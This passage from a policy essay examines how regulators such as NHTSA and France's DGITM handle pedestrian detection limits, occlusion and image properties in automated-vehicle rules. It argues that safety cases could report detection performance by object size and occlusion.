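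The hidden-child test also measures how fast the car reacts to a newly visible child, rather than detection at a given occlusion ratio. Parked cars hide the child until shortly before the crossing, and then the child comes into full view. The test therefore gives little information about how the car responds to a child who remains half hidden for several seconds. FMVSS 127 specifies this test only in daylight, so no part of the standard combines a hidden child with dusk.

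The future of the US rule is uncertain. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test, among other changes. In January 2025, NHTSA delayed the effective date of these changes in a notice of the same title (2025). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, has asked a federal court to review the whole rule. Manufacturers would have to comply by September 2029, but the litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have left them unsure whether, when and in what form the rule will take effect, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, April 2026).

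### Why regulators leave object properties out

DGITM's strongest argument is that if the ODD depended on which pedestrians the system can recognise, a level 3 car would be highly automated for some of them and only partly automated for others. The driver would then have to expect the system to hand back control unpredictably. DGITM considers it very ambitious to expect drivers to learn such limits for one system, and even less realistic for every system they might use. It also fears that this would make it unclear who is responsible after a crash.

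This argument seems right for a private car, though manufacturers already ask something similar of drivers when they state a pedestrian height limit in the owner's manual. It hardly applies to a driverless shuttle, because no passenger has to take over. The operator and the approval authority read the shuttle's declaration, and they can understand a table of recall by occlusion ratio.

Regulators are also concerned with enforceability. DGITM wants every ODD limit to be measurable and observable by the system or its supporting equipment, and the European regulation requires the vehicle to detect when a condition no longer holds. As with run-time monitoring, this is a reason to leave out object-level descriptors but not image-level ones.

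Technology neutrality is a better reason to keep image-level descriptors out of a general rule. In comments on the draft GTR, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026). A legal limit on image blur would not apply to a lidar, and a minimum height in pixels would have to change with every new lens. Height in metres and ambient light in lux avoid this problem, which is probably why they appear in the parking rule and the braking tests.

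Regulators can define an image property when they need one. A regulation published on EUR-Lex, covering devices that show drivers the area close to the front and side of a vehicle, defines "luminance contrast" as the brightness ratio between an object and its immediate surroundings. The rule is meant to help a person see an object on a screen, so it can refer to the image without prescribing how a detector works.

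DGITM also worries about industrial secrecy, since a list of the objects a system can handle would reveal its detection capabilities. The European procedure already lets manufacturers keep their confidential safety analysis themselves, as long as they open it to the authority for inspection. They could record recall by pixel height and occlusion in that analysis without publishing the figures.

Manufacturers could also use a detailed declaration to avoid responsibility. A rule on driver assistance, also published on EUR-Lex, distinguishes automated systems by their ability to manage all situations reasonably expected within their ODD. If a manufacturer could limit its ODD to pedestrians who are at least half visible, it could argue that it wasn't responsible for the others. The parking rule shows how to prevent this, by combining the declared size with a duty to avoid every collision.

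### The case for more detail

Some of DGITM's own points support including object properties. It accepts that an ODD, taken literally, should cover every hazard the system can handle safely, and it gives the size and speed of vulnerable road users as examples of what the system must recognise. It also notes that fog, rain and brightness affect recognition, and that objects in dense traffic hide one another. It leaves the targets out of the ODD for practical reasons, but supports a common minimum list of hazards for test scenarios.

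One of its objections to standard descriptors is that systems differ: one system may recognise a pedestrian more by speed than by size. The nuScenes results for lidar detectors support this objection, but they are also a reason to ask each manufacturer which properties matter for its own system. EASA's guidance for aviation already takes this approach to learned components.

Road regulators could do the same without changing what they ask of drivers. The public ODD would keep weather, light, road type and perhaps sightlines, while the safety case would report performance by object size, distance and occlusion. The UN could add such a requirement in its next round of drafting. A work plan summarised by GlobalAutoRegs includes at least two rounds of amendments to Regulation 185 and GTR 26, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.
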